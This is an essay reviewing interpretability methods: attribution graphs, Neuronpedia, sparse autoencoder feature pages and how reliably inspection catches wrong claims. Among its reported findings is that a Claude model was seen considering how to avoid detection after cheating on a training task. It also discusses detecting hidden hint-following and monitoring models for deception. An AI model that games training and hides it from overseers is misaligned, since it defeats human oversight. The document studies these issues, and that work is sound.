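A successful test would support a claim about Gemma. It would also show that the method can find a two-step calculation in a model other than Anthropic's, which would make the Haiku result more plausible without confirming it. A failed test would not refute the Haiku result, since Gemma-2-2b is a much weaker model and its graphs initially used a different kind of transcoder, with a separate one for each layer. Readers can easily forget that a test on Gemma doesn't settle the Haiku result, because Neuronpedia displays both models' graphs in the same interface. They can change the prompt or the value of a feature only for Gemma.

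### Tests of the method on open models

By August 2025, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. That month, researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint review on the site. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. For example, Gemma-2-2b also activated Texas features and then features for saying "Austin", alongside a shortcut. In Llama-3.2-1b, Hanna and Mueller found features that track where clauses end. Changing these features changed how the model continued ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". The review is valuable evidence that the software works outside Anthropic, but it is not an independent audit, because the method's inventors are among its lead authors.

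Goodfire also ran a harder test, applying the method to a behaviour that Hanna and colleagues had already explained by other means. GPT-2 is given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and should complete it with a number above 11. Goodfire's graph contained sensible features, including one that is active only when the first year ends in a number close to 11 and that promotes larger numbers. It also contained one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The graph differed somewhat from the earlier study's explanation, with many features that respond only to a narrow range of years. Goodfire suspects this is because training rewards transcoders for using few features at a time.

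Addition gives a similar result. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show no helix, but they do show features that work like entries in a lookup table, each for a particular combination of inputs. The joint review concludes that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry. Ameisen and colleagues see less conflict, and describe their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the same calculation. Both views could be right, since a graph may correctly predict what happens on 36 + 59 and still give a poor idea of how the model adds in general.

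The more serious worry is unfaithfulness, meaning that a transcoder may produce the right output through different steps from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Transcoders trained separately for each layer show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over many layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapses the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, so its graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If the reinforcement does occur in the model, the simpler graph is wrong about how the model works.

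They also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph assigns. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good enough for choosing what to test but leaves many individual errors. Separately, they disturbed the 18-layer model and its replacement in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers.

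They reply that a graph is a source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to test on the real model. This is a fair defence of the case studies that include such tests, but it doesn't cover a graph that someone generates on Neuronpedia and shares without testing it.

Some graphs are of little use even as hypotheses. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it answers "B" because of a feature on the correct option, "1945", but not how it found that option. The model finds it through attention, which the method takes as given. When a user hides a request for malware behind scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace what caused the refusal. The joint review also lists error nodes as a frequent obstacle.

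Researchers have since begun to include attention in attribution graphs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes graphs by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that add features for the attention layers and list what made the model attend from one token to another. Readers can generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model.

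### Neuronpedia and the releases of 2026

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small. For a time it was a game in which players submitted more than 10,000 explanations of neurons, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's, as its founder recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025). In March 2025 Lin released the site's code and over four terabytes of data on 11 models. Anyone can now run a copy, so the evidence no longer depends on one website staying online. By autumn 2026 Neuronpedia held over five terabytes of data and listed about 40 models. Anthropic is one of its funders.

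The largest addition was Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025. It includes SAEs and transcoders for 10 versions of Gemma 3, and Neuronpedia has pages for more than 64 million of their features. Some of these models are chat models, so readers can study features in the kind of system people use. But a page on Neuronpedia doesn't guarantee quality. Lin and colleagues warn that their viewer for an experimental OpenAI model has "not yet been fully validated".

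Two newer methods from Anthropic produce words directly, without a dictionary of features. One of them, the natural language autoencoder, is a pair of language models: the first describes a model's activity in English, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the method showed Claude Mythos Preview considering how to avoid detection after it cheated on a training task. The method also helped researchers find the training data that had caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer some English questions in other languages. Outsiders can't check either result, but the Opus one is easier to believe because it led to data that the researchers could examine separately.

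Readers can try natural language autoencoders on Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, for which Anthropic trained public versions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) warn that the descriptions these produce can be confabulated, and ask for reliable benchmarks that are hard to game. A version for a 1.5-billion-parameter model handled simple concepts surprisingly well, but Neuronpedia could not use it to reproduce more complex results, such as planning in poetry.

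Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It lists the words that a model's activity at a given token makes the model more likely to say, either next or later on. It finds these words by averaging, over many texts, how much a small change in the activity would change the model's output scores. When a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers correctly, and the lens ranks "spiders" first, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Within days, Neuronpedia offered lenses for 36 models. *JLence*, an outsider's project, rebuilt the method from its written description on four small Qwen and Gemma models, so the description was detailed enough to follow.

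There is less evidence that the findings on Claude carry over to other models. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, examines prompts like "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". In Claude, replacing the intermediate concept, France, in the middle layers changed the answer more effectively than replacing the answer itself, Paris, which suggests that Claude works out the country first. The reviewer found the evidence convincing, but in a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two replacements were about equally effective on some prompts.

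The reviewer also expected the lens to list concepts that the model was not using. A commenter on the review had tested this in a preregistered experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, using the lens to detect whether the model had silently followed a hint. The lens did not find hidden hints where there were none, with a score that the commenter describes as chance. On new data it scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a simple method based on word counts in the transcript, but this lead was smaller than the commenter's preset margin for success.

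## Whether inspection catches wrong claims

### Cases where inspection changed a conclusion

In early 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried to fix a known fault in their autoencoders. The penalty that keeps most features inactive also makes the remaining activations smaller than they should be. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a replacement penalty for each activation f:

(A/B) tanh(Bf)

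where A and B are constants. The slope of this penalty is A when f is near zero and shrinks towards zero as f grows. It therefore still pushes a barely active feature to zero but leaves a strongly active one almost alone.

The new autoencoders were better on the usual measurements, often by a wide margin. For the same number of active features, they preserved more of the model's performance. But their features were much harder to interpret. The researchers traced this to features that were active far too often, some on more than 10% of tokens. They adjusted the constants and tried several variations on the autoencoder, but nothing solved the problem, so they set the idea aside.

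This episode is behind Olah and Jermyn's warning about summary statistics, and it is good evidence that inspection can catch an error that standard metrics miss. Numbers were still useful, since a count of how often each feature was active explained the problem. A later note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses a tanh penalty again, combined with a different activation function and a small extra penalty on inactive features. The researchers who caught the error had also trained the autoencoders, so the episode is weak evidence that outsiders with a browser would catch one.

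Outsiders have used Anthropic's published examples to dispute its labels. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" and estimates by eye that it fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. The post also argues that if someone used the code-error feature to shut down an AI system, its weak activations on other text would cause false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors. A commenter suggested weighting each activation by its size, because removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones.

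Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, doubted that a feature labelled "Rwanda" represents the country, because it isn't active on the word "Rwanda". A careful reader can notice this gap, but it doesn't prove the label wrong. Another feature may cover the word, as one does for the Arabic prefix "al-", but Burget couldn't check this without access to the model. Both posts dispute how to read the evidence, and neither shows that a result Anthropic reported was false.

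### How a feature page can mislead

A label often fits a feature's strongest activations better than its weaker ones, as it did for the Arabic and Golden Gate features. Burget judged from Anthropic's plots that the labels were trustworthy only above an activation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, which few activations reach.

Even the examples that activate a feature most strongly can suggest different meanings in different datasets. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied an older language model before SAEs came into use. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked at the ten in each dataset that most strongly activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from three of the datasets each suggested a clear meaning, but the meanings were unrelated. The Quora questions asked about the meaning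 of songs, the sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates, and the sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

The researchers then tested how often they saw patterns when they didn't know what they were looking at. Two of them judged each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether it contained top examples or random sentences:

| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one saw a pattern |
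|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other, even if the direction has no meaning in the model. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the group of sentences furthest along a given direction differs between datasets.

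These figures are for neurons and whole sentences, so they may not apply to SAE features. They are still a good reason not to treat a tidy list of top examples as proof that a feature matters to the model. Anthropic's browsers sample from every activation interval, which helps with weak activations. It doesn't help with the choice of dataset, because all the intervals draw on the same texts. A browser could address that by showing examples from several datasets separately.

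Feature pages are also built from texts that activate the feature, so they give little information about sensitivity. A feature that responds to half of all harmful requests can have the same page as one that responds to all of them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured each feature's sensitivity by collecting 15 short texts that activate it, asking a language model to write 10 similar ones, and counting how many of those activated the feature. They didn't show the language model a label for the feature, so a bad label couldn't make a sensitive feature look insensitive.

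One study tested a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about 1 million features, trained on the open-weight model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (6%) were active on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

The gaps in sensitivity seem to be real, rather than caused by poor imitations among the new texts. Human judges compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

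The 6% figure probably doesn't hold for the whole dictionary. Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 features and kept only 2,061, because the rest were too rare or often stopped responding when the texts were shortened. They say this filtering may favour simpler features. They also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get larger, which is a concern for browsers with millions of features. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, where a general feature, say for mathematics, stays inactive on algebra because a more specific feature activates instead.

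Automated labels add another source of error. In early trials, Tian and colleagues gave the language model a label along with the examples, and the texts it wrote were less likely to activate the feature than when it had only the examples. They read samples and concluded that some labels were too general and imprecise.

The usual way of scoring labels is unlikely to catch a label that is too broad. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version, in which a language model reads the label and guesses which of 100 texts activate the feature. Half of the texts activate it, and the other half are random texts that don't. If a feature responds only to Ohio, the label "US states" would still score almost perfectly, because random texts seldom mention any state. A harder test would include texts about other states, such as Texas and Maine.

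### The dispute over random networks

If a method finds meaningful features even in a network that has learned nothing, finding them in a trained network proves little. Bricken and colleagues checked for this by applying their method to a shuffled copy of their one-layer model, which keeps the individual weights but loses the structure that training gave them.

Many of the copy's features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of broader contexts, such as computer code, and made no sense to the researchers. The researchers invited readers to confirm this in the browser, and concluded that training creates a richer structure than the text alone could explain.

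In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite result in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open-weight models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each model. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a label and then used it to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a text were the ones that activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they replaced every token's input with fresh noise, and the scores fell almost to chance.

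The two results can be reconciled. In the smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, in line with the 2023 result for a one-layer model. In the larger models, the features of random networks still tended to respond to just one or a few tokens, while in later layers those of trained networks responded to a wider range. A label such as "the word *file*" is easy to write and apply, so it gets a high score even though the feature reflects nothing the network has learned. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that high average scores are not enough, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. A person reading the pages would probably notice how many features respond to a single word, so inspection may work better here than the automated score.

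Inspection works less well on the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues built. They left the language model intact and restricted the SAE. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. This SAE scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a normal one. Its best features also looked abstract, with labels about kindness or future deadlines, so a reader would have no reason to suspect them.

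Even under this restriction, a feature's direction can move substantially toward a meaningful one. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The SAE could also learn the weights that determine when each feature is active, and therefore which texts appear on its page. With these weights fixed at random values instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. So coherent examples are some evidence that the SAE has learned when to activate a feature, but much weaker evidence that the feature's direction is one the model uses.

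Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic test, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Readers can't discover this kind of failure in a browser, because it has no pages for features the SAE missed. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

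*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making comparisons with random networks a routine statistical test. Researchers would apply the same method to the trained network and to B randomised ones. If the trained network's result beats all the others, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 randomised networks are enough to get below 0.05. The paper argues that such tests can take little compute, but they may take more for SAEs if each randomised network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE, so training 20 on that GPU would take ten days.

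The paper also answers several objections, including that the field needs better methods and not more statistics. It replies that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers have introduced case by case. It accepts that exploratory work, which generates hypotheses, doesn't need the full framework. Researchers could therefore still use Olah and Jermyn's signal of structure to find things, but claims about the typical feature would need a comparison. Even a successful test wouldn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits, which the paper considers the deeper problem.

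Readers of the 2023 browser can run a small test of this kind. One person picks five random features from the trained model and five from the shuffled one, and hides where they came from. A second person tries to pick out the five from the trained model. A person who guesses will get all five right once in 252 attempts on average. Success would show that the two sets look different, but not that any particular label is correct.

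### How well people judge features, and how many they can read

The two studies with human judges suggest that people are better at some parts of the task than others. In the BERT study, both judges saw a pattern in only 14% of the random sets, but a reader working alone has no second judge to check their judgment. The judges saw a pattern in 19 of 58 individual judgments, or about a third. They also differed widely in how many patterns they saw, from an average of 0.56 to 1.6 per set.

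The judges in the sensitivity study had the easier task of rating how well a new text matched a set of examples. They rated 96% of the genuine matches as indistinguishable or closely related, and gave neither rating to any of the 16 texts written for unrelated features. Both studies are small, but together they suggest that a sensible way to use a feature page is to write down a label after reading half of the examples, then check whether it fits the other half.

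No reader can inspect every feature in a large dictionary. At one minute each, reading all 34 million in Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder would take about 64 years without a break, or nearly 300 years of full-time work. Reading only the roughly 12 million features that were active in their sample would still take 23 years without a break.

Random sampling solves part of this problem, because a few dozen pages are enough to test a claim about the typical feature, however large the dictionary is. But sampling is a poor way to find rare errors. Suppose 100 of the 12 million active features had labels that were wrong in some dangerous way. A random sample of 300 features would have a 0.25% chance of including any of them. Anyone who plans to rely on a particular feature, for example to monitor a model for deception, has to examine that feature directly.

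Automated scoring can cover far more features, and it has become cheaper. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues estimated that having a language model predict the activations of 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000. In newer tests, the model only has to sort texts by whether the feature is active. But the scores can be high for labels that are too broad and for features of random networks. They can also be too low. Tian and colleagues read examples for features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores, and found that most looked interpretable. The scores seem most useful for choosing which feature pages people should read, such as pages for features that score well for interpretability but badly for sensitivity.

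### Inspection compared with replication

Another way to check a paper is to repeat its work on a different model. Nanda (2023) did this for *Towards Monosemanticity* soon after it appeared, in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. He trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on an open-weight model with one layer of 2,048 neurons. The training took about 12 hours on a single GPU. He also published the trained autoencoders and his code.

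Many of the features were interpretable, including one for headlines and another for phrases like "and I", so the main result held up. Nanda's evidence about the typical feature is weaker. Six of the first eight ordinary features he looked at seemed interpretable, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 97%. The ordinary features also exclude about 60% of his features, which were active on fewer than one token in 10,000 and didn't seem interpretable. If three-quarters of the ordinary features have a clear meaning, they make up only about 30% of the dictionary.

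The weights that determine when each rare feature is active were nearly identical across the group. For 97.5% of the features, this row of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average, although the features' directions looked unrelated. A second autoencoder with a different random start produced almost the same average row, so Nanda suspected that it reflected something real about the model. He couldn't work out what it meant, and he warned that a bug in his training code may have affected some of the results.

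A few months later, Anthropic's researchers suggested that training never gave these features a useful direction and so kept pushing their activations down. The features ended up relying almost entirely on a few neurons that are weakly active on nearly all text, which gave training another way to keep the features inactive. On this account, the cluster comes from a fault in the training method rather than a hidden concept in the model.

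Reading feature pages would probably not have shown anyone that the rare features were similar. A reader would have seen thousands of them with no clear meaning, each with its own examples, and could easily have dismissed them one at a time. Nanda found the similarity by comparing their weights, and only a second training run could show that it was not an accident of the first. But his replication can't settle whether A/1/3450 responds to Arabic script, because his autoencoder has different features from a different model, so a reader still needs that feature's own page to check the label.
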